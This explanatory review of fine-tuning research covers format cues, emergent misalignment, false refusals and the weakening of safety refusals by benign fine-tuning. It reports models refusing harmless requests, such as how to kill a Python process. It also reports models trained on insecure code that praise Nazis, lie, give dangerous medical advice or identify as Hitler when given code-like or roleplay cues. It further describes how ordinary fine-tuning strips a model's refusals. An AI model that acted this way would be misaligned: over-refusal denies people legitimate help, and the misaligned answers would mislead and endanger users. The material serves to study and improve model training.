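Modern assistants are unlikely to answer everything with "True", because they train on many datasets with different formats. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found narrower failures, in which models had learned to associate a format with an incidental feature of the prompt.

Researchers traced several cases in Tülu 3 to its training data, which its developers published. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in that data, and 85% of those uses come from a single coding dataset. Tülu 3 sometimes responded to formal vocabulary with unrequested code. Other training examples used labels such as "Context:" and asked for a yes-or-no answer. When the researchers put 1,500 logic questions into the same layout, without asking for short answers, Tülu 3's responses became 70% shorter and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B,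 which had different training data, barely changed.

The researchers also searched for failures in commercial models released in late 2025. GPT-5.1 turned a list of plans for sunny, rainy and snowy days into a Python program. In a larger search for unnecessary code, 32% of the final outputs from Claude Opus 4.5 contained it, compared with 47% for Tülu 3 and none for GPT-5.1. These figures don't estimate how often users see the problem, because the search kept refining its prompts to provoke it. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts to the Claude models made the failures much rarer.

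Later training did not reliably remove the habits. In Tülu 3, preference training and reinforcement learning strengthened some and weakened others. The 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions all showed the habits that the researchers measured across model sizes.

### Can insecure code change more than code?

Code can also imply a purpose, and a model may generalise from that purpose as well as from the format. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on programming requests answered with insecure code. The users had not asked for security flaws, and the answers did not mention them. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the tuned models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice when asked about things other than code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

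Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that harmful answers in the original study made up 20% of responses to eight questions that Betley and colleagues had chosen because they produced interesting behaviour, but only 6% of responses to 48 questions fixed in advance. The 6% rate is the better estimate for unrelated questions in general.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure answers to the same requests, and on insecure answers to users who said they wanted them for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither set of models showed broad misalignment in their tests. They suggested that secretly inserting flaws implies bad intentions, while giving a teacher flawed examples does not.

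#### Did code-like prompts make it worse?

The original team noticed that harmful answers were more common when a question resembled a coding task. Dubiński and colleagues measured this effect in models trained on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They asked the eight original questions with and without a system prompt instructing the model to write its answer inside a Python string.

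| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, ordinary prompt | GPT-4o, code-like prompt | GPT-4.1, ordinary prompt | GPT-4.1, code-like prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

The requested format had become a cue for harmful content, much as formal words became a cue for code in Tülu 3. Training on even 5% insecure code produced some harmful answers to code-like prompts.

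A weaker version of the effect also appeared in one of the original controls. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code meant for teaching gave almost no harmful answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of their answers were harmful when the question mentioned preparing material for a class. GPT-4o showed hardly any such change.

#### How general is the effect?

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, then tested 12 open models. They trained each model on secure code and, separately, on insecure code, then compared the results to rule out damage that any fine-tuning might cause. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became significantly more misaligned in both runs, while three others did so in one.

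They argue that the effect comes from training too long. In five of the seven affected runs, they could stop training before misalignment appeared and keep at least 90% of what the model had learned about writing insecure code. But they called a checkpoint safe if they found no statistically significant difference from the secure version, so they could have missed a small one.

Early stopping is less promising as a way to prevent unwanted formats. In the true-or-false experiment, the format became dominant at the beginning of training, so a run short enough to avoid it might be too short for the model to learn the task.

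Studies also disagree about the role of model size. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment only in models with more than 200 billion weights. Yet *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) lists Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct among the models most affected in the original study. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight open models on several datasets and found clear increases in misalignment in some much smaller ones. Qwen3-8B scored 0.236 on its measure of susceptibility, and Gemma-3-4B scored 0.217. The two newest models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, scored 0.079 and 0.001, but newer models were not consistently less susceptible across all eight. These studies used datasets and tests too different to settle whether size itself matters.

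### Which remedies work?

#### Mixing in other data

Wang and colleagues trained mT5 on the true-or-false task and English–French translation together. The model then scored 15.8% on TriviaQA, close to its original 17.6% and far above the 0.2% it scored after true-or-false training alone. But the mixture helped little with other kinds of output. The XSum score fell from 6.4 before training to 0.4. With two-stage training on the same mixture, it was 4.5.

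Mixing therefore helps most when the added examples resemble the requests that should not get the learned format. Poems in the training data would make the parcel company's model less likely to answer poem requests with JSON, but they might not prevent a JSON answer to an email that mentions an order number and needs an ordinary reply.

Another option is to train the model on good data afterwards. Dubiński and colleagues further trained a GPT-4o model, already trained on insecure code, on 10,000 helpful conversations. Its rate of harmful answers to code-like prompts fell to 0.41%, still about ten times the rate for ordinary prompts, so a standard test would have missed most of the remaining harmful answers.

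#### Varying the format

Murray and colleagues provide the closest evidence on varied formats. Tülu 3 often ended mathematical answers with "I hope it is correct", a phrase that accompanied 93% of a certain kind of two-part problem in its training data. When the researchers varied the share of those problems that included the phrase, models trained on a larger share used it more often, and models that never saw it in SFT didn't use it at all.

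A second experiment tested whether counterexamples would also remove a useful habit. About 250 training examples corrected questions with false premises, such as one asking when James Watt invented the airplane. The trained model then rejected some true premises too, denying that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod. Adding similar questions with true premises to the training data reduced these mistakes, and the trained models still rejected more than 90% of the false premises.

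For record A, this suggests pairing emails that need a JSON log with similar emails that need a written reply. The company could also include log requests that specify different fields, so that the model has to use the instruction to choose the fields. Neither experiment varied the layout of answers to the same task, so this advice goes beyond their results.

#### Tying the format to an instruction

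An instruction that states when a format applies may teach the model very little if it appears in every training example. Wang and colleagues tested something similar by adding a sample question and answer to each training prompt. In the true-or-false training, where every sample had the same format, the TriviaQA score still fell to 0.03%. In the training that mixed true-or-false questions with translation, where the samples differed, adding them raised the score for summaries of how-to articles from 0.7 to 4.3, close to the original 4.6.

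A model can also attach an instruction to the wrong cue. In inoculation prompting, developers train a model with a system prompt that makes an unwanted behaviour seem requested, then remove the prompt when they use the model. Dubiński and colleagues tried this with a dataset that led GPT-4.1 to identify as Hitler when a question used a distinctive answer format. They trained the model with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character".

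When given no system prompt, models trained without the instruction called themselves Hitler in 31% of answers, while nine of the ten models trained with it almost never did. Given the instruction, those nine did so almost every time. Some also did so when told never to adopt unexpected characters. When the training instruction was worded differently, the behaviour returned only with prompts very similar to it.

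A system prompt saying "Reply in JSON" could fail in the same way if the parcel company includes it with every record A and uses no system prompt in the other examples. The model might then write JSON whenever there is a system prompt, even one that says "Reply in plain English". The company can prevent this by including instructions for both formats in the training data, with matching answers.

It can then test the two parts separately by asking for a plain-English answer to a familiar email and a JSON log of an unfamiliar one. A request for a poem about order 48213 would show whether the model had learned the order number as its cue instead.

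## How do refusal examples teach a model when to refuse and in what words?

Record C answers a request for a stranger's address with two sentences. The first, "I'm sorry, but I can't give you another customer's address", is a refusal statement, the stock sentence that declines a request. The second, "We keep addresses private to protect the people who order from us", is a rationale, which explains why. A model that learns too broad a rule from such records may also refuse to tell a customer which address the company has for her own parcel. Refusing a harmless request like hers is called a false refusal.

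### Refusing for safety, lack of knowledge and scope

Record C is a safety refusal, a category that includes refusals to protect privacy. A model may also refuse because it doesn't know the answer, or because the request falls outside the job its developer gave it.

| Reason | Request | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | "What is the home address of the customer who ordered it?" | "I can't give you another customer's address." |
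| Lack of knowledge | "Which street is my driver on right now?" | "I don't have live information about your driver." |
| Scope | "Which laptop should I buy?" | "I can only help with parcels." |

These refusals sound alike but depend on different facts. The answer about the driver becomes wrong once the company connects the model to its tracking system. The model could safely answer the laptop question, and should decline only because the company wants a parcel assistant. To teach that rule, the company needs examples near the boundary of what the assistant should answer, such as a question about customs charges on a parcel.

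Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, studied whether the first two kinds of refusal share an internal mechanism. They built 213 sets of four prompts with the same topic and similar wording. In each set, one prompt asked about something fictional or unverifiable, one asked for something sensitive, and the other two were harmless, answerable versions of these. They kept only the sets in which all six test models refused the first two prompts and answered the others.

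For each kind of refusal, they subtracted the model's internal representation of each harmless prompt from that of its refused counterpart and averaged the differences. The two averages pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were closest. A simple classifier trained to recognise safety refusals also recognised knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy. One trained on knowledge refusals recognised safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%.

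The two kinds of refusal differed most clearly in the last layers. Both were associated with words such as "sorry", but knowledge refusals were more associated with "presently" and safety refusals with "illegal" and "privacy". Son and colleagues conclude that a model first selects refusal and then the reason for it. If so, training on one kind could make the other more common. Their prompts did not include scope refusals, such as "I can only help with parcels", so the results don't show whether those work the same way.

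### Does the order of training matter?

Son and colleagues also trained three instruction-tuned models to refuse both for lack of knowledge and for safety. The knowledge data taught the models to decline questions they couldn't answer. The safety data came from *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which pairs harmless prompts that sound alarming with careful answers.

The table shows how often each model refused the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest. These prompts resemble dangerous ones, as a question about how to kill a Python process does.

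| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 26.4% | 35.3% | 82.8% |
| Knowledge only | 59.6% | 54.8% | 68.6% |
| Safety only | 12.4% | 20.4% | 79.6% |
| Knowledge, then safety | 15.2% | 18.2% | 32.4% |
| Safety, then knowledge | 74.8% | 65.8% | 84.2% |
| Both mixed together | 16.0% | 22.4% | 35.8% |

Training on safety data last led to far fewer false refusals than training on knowledge data last, and it preserved more general ability. Llama's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 62.9% before this training, 61.8% when safety data came last, 55.4% when the two were mixed and 46.6% when knowledge data came last.

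Son and colleagues suggest that starting with safety training suppresses answers in general. A simpler explanation for part of the result is that FalseReject teaches models to answer alarming but harmless prompts, and later knowledge training may undo this. But safety training followed by knowledge training produced more false refusals than knowledge training alone, so the order must also matter in some other way.

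Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested the same released Qwen and Gemma models and got very different percentages. Qwen refused 87% of the harmful requests in the AdvBench test, where Son and colleagues report 12%. For Gemma on the harmless XSTest prompts, the two papers give 24% and 83%. Differences in prompting or scoring could explain these gaps, so the table is a better guide to the effect of order than to how often these models refuse.

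### What if the training data contains too many refusals?

A calculation shows why OpenAI warns against training data with 60% refusals when only 5% of answers should be refusals.

Suppose the word "address" appears in half of the requests the parcel company's model should refuse and in a tenth of the others. Bayes' rule gives the odds that refusing is right when the word appears:

$$\frac{P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{cue})}{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{cue})} = \frac{P(\text{refuse})}{P(\text{answer})} \times \frac{P(\text{cue} \mid \text{refuse})}{P(\text{cue} \mid \text{answer})}$$

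The last fraction is 0.5 divided by 0.1, so the cue multiplies the odds by five in both settings, but the counts give very different starting odds.

| Per 1,000 prompts | Training data | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Contain the cue and need a refusal | 300 | 25 |
| Contain the cue and need an answer | 40 | 95 |
| Share of prompts with the cue where refusing is right | 88% | 21% |

A model that has learned only this cue, and always picks the more probable response, will refuse every prompt that contains it. In use, it will wrongly refuse 95 requests for every 25 it correctly refuses. Another 25 requests that it should refuse don't contain the cue, so it will answer them. If the software instead samples responses according to their training probabilities, the model will refuse about half of all requests, since refusing was also right for 45% of training prompts without the cue.

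With this cue, the model would start answering prompts that mention an address once refusals made up less than a sixth of the training data. The proportion matters less if the model learns a better cue. If it could always tell whose address the customer wanted, refusing would be right in the same cases in training and in use.

### What happens when researchers take a refusal apart?

The standard recipe for refusal training goes back to *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), in which Bianchi and colleagues added harmful requests with safe refusals to ordinary instruction data. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, training data with about 5% refusals was often enough for models to respond safely to about 95% of harmful prompts. The models also refused some harmless requests. In the original safety data, 1,922 of 2,163 responses begin with a refusal and then give a reason, as record C does.

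Kim and Kim tested which part of a refusal example causes false refusals. They combined 1,024 general examples with 256 refusals from the Safety-Tuned LLaMAs data, and had another model rewrite the refusals in several ways while keeping the requests the same. Some versions moved the refusal statement to the middle or end, and others removed the statement or the rationale.

They also made two kinds of rationale, request-specific and generic. For a request about counterfeit money, the request-specific rationale is that counterfeiting money is illegal, and the generic one is only that this kind of behaviour is illegal.

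They then fine-tuned four base models with LoRA on each version. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's compliance rate, the share of requests it answered rather than refused. A higher rate is better on XSTest and OKTest, which contain harmless requests, and a lower rate is better on AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, which contain harmful ones.

| Refusals in the training data | XSTest | OKTest | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct |
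|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, then rationale | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
| Statement in the middle | 58% | 52% | 3% | 3% |
| Statement at the end | 60% | 54% | 2% | 4% |
| Statement only | 48% | 44% | 3% | 2% |
| Rationale only | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
| Generic rationale only | 66% | 60% | 3% | 2% |
| Request-specific rationale only | 80% | 72% | 4% | 5% |

The model trained on refusal statements and rationales refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, but the model trained only on rationales gave step-by-step instructions. When asked how to blow up a house, the second model gave no instructions and replied that doing so was illegal and dangerous, so it could decline without a refusal statement.

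Answer length doesn't explain the difference. When Kim and Kim cut each rationale to its first sentence, making it about as long as a refusal statement, compliance on XSTest was 74%. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the test prompts didn't close the gap between the models either.

#### Was the model less safe?

Removing the statement raised compliance with the harmful requests in MaliciousInstruct from 2% to 6%. Kim and Kim tested eight models of different sizes with the same amount of safety data. Removing the statement raised the compliance rate by four to six percentage points in four models and by one point or less in the other four. When GPT-5.1 judged the Llama answers instead, the compliance rates were 0% with the statement and 2% without it.

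Other tests showed less of a drawback. On four sets of harmful requests that included jailbreaks, which use deceptive wording to get around a model's training, Llama complied with an average of 21% of requests with the statement and 20% without it. Scores for general ability changed little on average, although Qwen2.5-7B solved 69% of a set of maths problems after rationale-only training, compared with 76% after training on both parts.

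#### Do more refusal examples make it worse?

Kim and Kim also raised the number of refusal examples from 256 to 2,048. This increased the share of refusals in the training data from a fifth to two-thirds, close to the imbalance in OpenAI's warning.

As refusals became a larger share of the training data, Llama-3.1-8B's compliance on the harmless XSTest prompts fell from 48% to 16% when the refusals contained only statements, from 39% to 35% when they contained statements and rationales, and from 71% to 70% when they contained only rationales. The larger datasets also meant more training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of proportion. Still, the damage from too many refusals seems to depend heavily on what the refusals say. A model that sees the same short sentence in two-thirds of its training answers may learn to use it by default.

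### Why does a fixed opening cause false refusals?

The effect does not depend on the word "sorry". Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before each rationale-only response. They did not add this opening to the general examples, so it always came before a reason not to help. In another version, they kept a refusal statement at the start but used 15 wordings of it.

| Compliance on harmless XSTest prompts | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
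|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual refusal statement | 39% | 49% | 44% | 37% |
| 15 varied refusal statements | 55% | 63% | 44% | 43% |
| "Thank you for asking!" | 44% | 55% | 51% | 54% |
| Rationale only | 71% | 75% | 68% | 65% |

The friendly opening caused many false refusals in every model. After training with this opening, Llama thanked a user for asking how to fix a cracked pipe, warned that working with pipes could be dangerous, and recommended a plumber. The rationale-only version explained how to use epoxy putty.

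When refusals share a fixed opening, the model can start refusing before it has written anything about the request. Training on each of the 256 refusal records raises the probability of nearly the same first words, so anything their prompts have in common can become a cue for those words. A rationale often begins by naming what was requested, as in "Counterfeiting money is illegal", so training on rationales is spread over many different openings.

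Kim and Kim's measurements of entropy support this explanation. Entropy shows how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

On harmful prompts, the average entropy of Llama's first token was 0.04 after training with statements and rationales, so one token was nearly always much more likely than the rest. After training with rationales alone, the average was 1.11, about the same as for three equally likely tokens.

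On this test, varying the refusal statement helped Llama and Mistral, did little for Qwen and did nothing for Gemma. It also made some models less safe. Mistral's compliance with the harmful AdvBench requests rose from 1% to 10%, and Gemma's from 1% to 6%. So the parcel company can't assume that writing 15 different apologies for record C will solve the problem.

#### Can one word become a cue?

Kim and Kim also tried to create false refusals tied to particular words. They trained a separate model for each of the words "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". In each model's training data, refusal statements appeared only in the roughly 51 responses to requests containing its word. All other refusals gave only a rationale. The researchers then tested 50 harmless prompts for each word.

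Llama's compliance fell from 88% to 72% on prompts containing "shoot" when that word had triggered the statement in training. It fell from 64% to 52% on "steal", from 80% to 70% on "drug" and from 82% to 76% on "kill".

The result for "money" is harder to interpret. Compliance fell from 60% to 36% when "money" was the chosen word, but it also fell to 42% in all four models trained with other words. Only about six of the 24 percentage points, or three answers out of 50, therefore seem specific to the word. The overall pattern supports the idea that a model can learn to link a refusal statement to a word, but the size of the effect for any one word is uncertain.

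### How far do these results apply?

The scoring may exaggerate the difference between training versions because it favors a model trained never to write refusal statements. For harmless prompts, Kim and Kim told the judge to count any answer with a refusal or disclaimer as a refusal, even if it then gave the requested information. For example, one answer about football counted as a refusal because it began with a disclaimer that a language model can't shoot a goal, although the rest explained how to improve one's shooting.

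Human reviewers agreed well with the judge, but they checked only answers from the rationale-only model, so their agreement doesn't show whether the judge was too strict with models that apologized and then helped. The answers about balloons and pipes show that some of the difference was real, and a customer may also dislike a needless apology, but the tests don't show how much of the difference came from the apology alone.

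Kim and Kim trained base models so that earlier refusal training wouldn't affect the results. The parcel company would probably start from an instruction-tuned model, which has already learned when to refuse. The released Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 85% of the harmless XSTest prompts while complying with 4% to 7% of harmful requests. It answered more of the harmless prompts than any experimental version of the same base model, so removing refusal statements might help it less or disrupt what it already does well.

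Removing refusal statements from the examples did raise compliance without fine-tuning. Kim and Kim gave base models five sample exchanges in the prompt, three of which were refusals. When they removed the refusal statements from these samples, Llama's compliance on XSTest rose from 52% to 81%.

For record C, the company could put the reason first and name the request: "A home address is private information, so I can't tell you where the customer who ordered parcel 51907 lives." This still makes the refusal clear to the customer. Kim and Kim tested a late statement and a request-specific rationale separately, so their results don't show how well the two work together.

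### Do trigger phrases explain false refusals?

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces false refusals to harmless wording in harmful training requests. For example, a request for help making a fake testimonial video also contains the harmless phrases "can you help me" and "create a video". The training example pairs the whole request with a refusal, so the model can learn to treat these phrases as cues to refuse too. Xue and colleagues call such cues refusal triggers.

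To find the triggers, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training request and keep everything else. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally. They also made three increasingly loose paraphrases of each trigger. The loosest paraphrase of the filing cabinet trigger was only about obtaining documents safely from an office.

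They then trained a Llama 3 model that other developers had altered to refuse very little, with a weight of 0.2 on the refusals and 0.8 on ordinary answers. After training, the model refused 71% of the triggers, up from 4%. It also refused 71% of the closest paraphrases, 64% of the middle ones and 45% of the loosest. False refusals became less common as the wording moved away from the training requests, but they extended well beyond exact phrases.

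Another explanation is that an update on one prompt also affects others that the model processes similarly. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, researchers at Huawei estimated the strength of this link, the $K$ in Ren and Sutherland's formula, among three groups of 25 prompts: harmful ones, harmless ones that look harmful, and ordinary ones. The link between the harmful prompts and their harmless lookalikes was strong and stayed fairly stable throughout SFT, so teaching the model to refuse the harmful prompts also pushed it towards refusing the lookalikes.

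They found the same tendency when they repeated the Safety-Tuned LLaMAs recipe with 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals. As training continued, models more often refused both harmful prompts and harmless prompts that resembled them. Even an ordinary question about hurricanes had about a 10% chance of being refused in the early and middle stages, though that figure comes from a single prompt.

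The two explanations are compatible. Trigger phrases may be what harmful and harmless prompts have in common, and learning dynamics describe how training on one kind of prompt changes the response to the other. Neither explanation is complete, because both concentrate on the prompts. When Kim and Kim kept the prompts the same and changed only the responses, false refusals on XSTest fell from 61% to 29%. In Ren and Sutherland's terms, they changed the gradient $G$ as well as relying on the similarity $K$.

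### Which remedies reduce false refusals?

#### Matching harmless prompts to the refusals

Counterexamples can weaken cues for refusal, as they do for unwanted formats. Xue and colleagues combined refusal examples with 248 harmless prompts made from their triggers, each with a normal answer. They compared this with training on the same refusals and about 22,000 ordinary examples from Alpaca. The table shows how often the altered Llama 3 model refused harmless requests.

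| Harmless requests | Before refusal training | Refusals and Alpaca | Refusals and matched prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koala, general requests | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| GSM8K, maths problems | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| SQL-1k, database requests | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| OR-Bench, harmless lookalikes | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |

The matched prompts worked far better despite their small number, but they made refusal training slightly less effective. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, the model complied with 85.7% of requests before training, 1.4% after training with Alpaca, and 8.0% after training with the matched prompts. The learning-dynamics explanation predicts this drawback, because teaching a model to answer harmless requests also makes it more likely to answer the harmful ones they resemble.

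The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because the model trained without the method did unusually badly. It refused 96% of maths problems even after seeing 22,000 ordinary examples, whereas Kim and Kim's Llama model, trained with far fewer, still solved 57% of the problems in the same test. Xue and colleagues also say their method reduced refusals to below the starting level, but on all four tests above, their results for this model show higher refusal rates after training than before.

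#### Separating the prompts before teaching refusals

The Huawei researchers instead tried to weaken the link between harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes before teaching any refusals. They froze the model's later layers and used contrastive training on 500 harmful prompts and 250 harmless lookalikes. This training pulls the model's representations of prompts from the same group together and pushes the two groups apart, with a stronger push for pairs that are harder to distinguish. They then carried out ordinary refusal training.

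Their mathematical argument shows that, under certain assumptions,

$$\|K(x', x)\| \le c\,h_{x'}^{\top} Q\,h_x + \text{a small error}$$

Here $h_x$ and $h_{x'}$ are the model's representations of two prompts at the chosen layer, $Q$ weights their similarity and $c$ is a constant. Contrastive training reduces the right-hand side, which lowers the limit on how strongly an update can spread, but $K$ could stay the same if it was already below the new limit.

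The researchers report fewer false refusals with little loss of safety or general ability. However, they used XSTest's 250 harmless prompts both as their lookalikes and as one of their tests. A good score on that test could reflect familiarity with the prompts, so the results on other tests are better evidence.

Contrastive training also needs access to the model's internal layers, so the parcel company would need an open-weight model and its own training code. In contrast, it can add matched examples through an ordinary fine-tuning service.

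#### Training on difficult harmless requests

FalseReject has many more examples, with about 15,000 training prompts and 1,100 test prompts across 44 safety-related categories. The prompts all look harmful but have a legitimate interpretation.

To create the prompts, Zhang and colleagues had one language model write each one and another judge whether it was really unsafe. They then sent the prompt to a group of models and kept it only if at least one refused and a final check found it harmless. If a prompt failed, the first model revised it using the feedback. People also reviewed the test prompts.

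Each training answer distinguishes safe and unsafe interpretations of the request, explains the safe one in detail, gives guidance about the risks and ends with a cautious summary. This structure teaches a model to give partial help when the user's purpose is unclear. It would suit a question about mixing cleaning products better than a customer's request for the address of the nearest parcel depot, which doesn't call for a discussion of stalking.

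Zhang and colleagues report that SFT on FalseReject reduced unnecessary refusals without harming safety or general language ability. Son and colleagues' safety-only training had more mixed results. False refusals on XSTest fell by more than half for Llama but only from 82.8% to 79.6% for Gemma. Both models also lost general ability, with MMLU scores falling from 62.9% to 57.4% for Llama and from 71.2% to 56.7% for Gemma. Training that began with knowledge refusals avoided most of this loss, so training on FalseReject does not necessarily cause it.

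### Does a safer model have to refuse more?

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.03) between false refusals and compliance with harmful requests across 21 open-weight models. False refusal rates on OR-Bench ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
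| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Qwen did well on both measures, while Airavata refused many harmless requests and still answered harmful ones. A high refusal rate is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe.

This is consistent with the Huawei finding that both kinds of refusal rise together during training, because Al Hasan and Biswas compared finished models with different training data and methods, while the Huawei researchers followed models through one training recipe. Adding more refusals to the same recipe may involve a trade-off even if a better recipe can improve both results.

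The audit also found false refusals that resemble those caused by cue words. Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a message from someone who was proud to be Jewish, saying that it couldn't produce discriminatory content. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that demographic words alone can set off a refusal.

For the parcel company, the most useful counterexamples to record C are requests that share its words but that the model should answer. A customer might ask which delivery address is on her own order, or where to return a parcel she received by mistake. The company can put some of these requests in the training data and test the model on others, along with new requests for other people's addresses.

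## Why can harmless training data weaken refusals?

A model that refused harmful requests before fine-tuning may answer some of them afterwards, even if nothing in the training data was harmful. Suppose the parcel company trains an instruction-tuned model only on records A and B. Those records contain nothing about weapons, fraud or other people's addresses, but the tuned model might refuse fewer requests about all three topics. Researchers call training on harmless data benign fine-tuning.

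### How much do refusals weaken?

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) reported that harmless training data can weaken refusals in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* After one pass through the Alpaca instruction data, the share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

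In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two newer open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on Alpaca examples. They gave the models harmful requests from Qi and colleagues' test set, and GPT-4o mini judged whether each answer was unsafe. The table also shows scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Model and method | Unsafe answers: before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 | MMLU: before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 |
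|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 68.6% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.6% | 68.2% | 65.3% |
| Qwen, all weights | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 74.3% | 69.7% | 50.6% |
| Qwen, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.3% | 74.2% | 71.7% |

When training changed all the weights, five passes over 100 examples, or 25 updates, were enough to remove most refusals. Llama also lost almost 14 points on MMLU, although Guo and colleagues call the accompanying loss of general ability mild. After 5,000 examples, it scored little better than the 25% it could get by guessing. Because those runs damaged Llama broadly, Qwen's result after 100 examples is better evidence that refusals are especially fragile, since Qwen lost less than 5 points on MMLU.

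LoRA caused no increase in unsafe answers after 100 examples. After 5,000 examples, Llama's refusals had weakened a lot and Qwen's only slightly.

A perfect safety score before fine-tuning offered little protection. The researchers first trained two other versions of Llama, one on 256 extra refusals and the other on 10,000, until neither gave an unsafe answer on the test. Full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then raised their rates of unsafe answers to 85.7% and 59.6%, respectively.

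Specialist data can have a similar effect. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) used LoRA to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on maths problems, medical exam questions and general instructions. The tuned models gave harmful answers to 33–40% of the requests in three safety tests.

But fine-tuned models do not always lose their refusals. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined five published models that other developers had tuned for medicine, law or finance. Four answered at most 1% of plainly worded harmful requests, while the fifth, a finance version of Gemma-2-9B, answered 21%. All five answered a larger share of harmful questions from their own field, between 8% and 72%. The main comparison leaves out the original chat models, so fine-tuning may not have caused all of that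 weakness.

None of these studies used a dataset of customer service records or code, so their percentages don't predict what would happen to the parcel company's model.

### Why would harmless examples have any effect?

In a harmless dataset, every request gets an answer. As with the records that were all JSON, the loss can't favour "answer unless the request is harmful" over "answer everything". This explains why the data doesn't protect refusals, but not why a model would lose them faster than its knowledge of science.

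One suggestion is that a few unusual examples cause most of the loss of refusals. Guo and colleagues found that the choice of examples affected how many refusals the model lost, but randomly chosen examples also caused a large loss. The other explanations concern how the model produces a refusal.

#### The first few tokens

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues argue that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. Those tokens largely determine the rest, as the opening brace does in record A. Ordinary examples open with helpful words, so training on them can shift those first tokens away from refusal.

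Suppose a model opens its reply to a harmful request with a refusal 95% of the time, which is odds of 19 to 1. If training on harmless requests makes helpful openings more likely and lowers the natural logarithm of those odds by 4, the probability of refusing falls to 26%, even if the model's knowledge of what is harmful hasn't changed.

Guo and colleagues tested this indirectly by making tuned models start every reply with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry". Unsafe answers fell from 59.6% to 2.1% for the Llama version with 10,000 extra refusals, and from 85.7% to 34.8% for the version with 256. The researchers changed only the opening, so it clearly matters. But the second model still gave unsafe answers to about a third of the requests after apologising, so tuning had weakened more than its tendency to open with a refusal.

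#### The route from recognising harm to refusing

Guo and colleagues propose that a model first represents a request as harmful and then, in its last layers, turns that representation into a refusal. On this view, harmless training leaves the representation mostly intact but disrupts the step that turns it into a refusal.

They first measured how sensitive refusals are to small changes in the weights. For one block of weights, let $g_i$ be the gradient of the log probability of the $i$-th refusal. The sharpness of the block is

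$$A = \max_{\|v\|=1}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(g_i^{\top} v\right)^2$$

Here $v$ is a direction in which the weights could move, and $N$ is the number of refusals. High sharpness means a small step in the worst direction changes the refusals' probabilities a lot. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, sharpness in part of the last layer was 11.2 times as high as before for refusals, but only 1.2 times as high for answers to science questions.

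This increase in sharpness may be partly a result of weaker refusals rather than a cause of them. The gradient is close to zero when the model is nearly certain to refuse and grows as refusal becomes less likely, so any training that reduced refusals would also increase sharpness.

The researchers also converted the output of each intermediate layer into word scores, as if that layer were the last. In the tuned model, scores for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but scores for words that begin a helpful answer rose earlier and ended up higher. This is more direct evidence that the tendency to refuse had survived but was outweighed by the tendency to answer.

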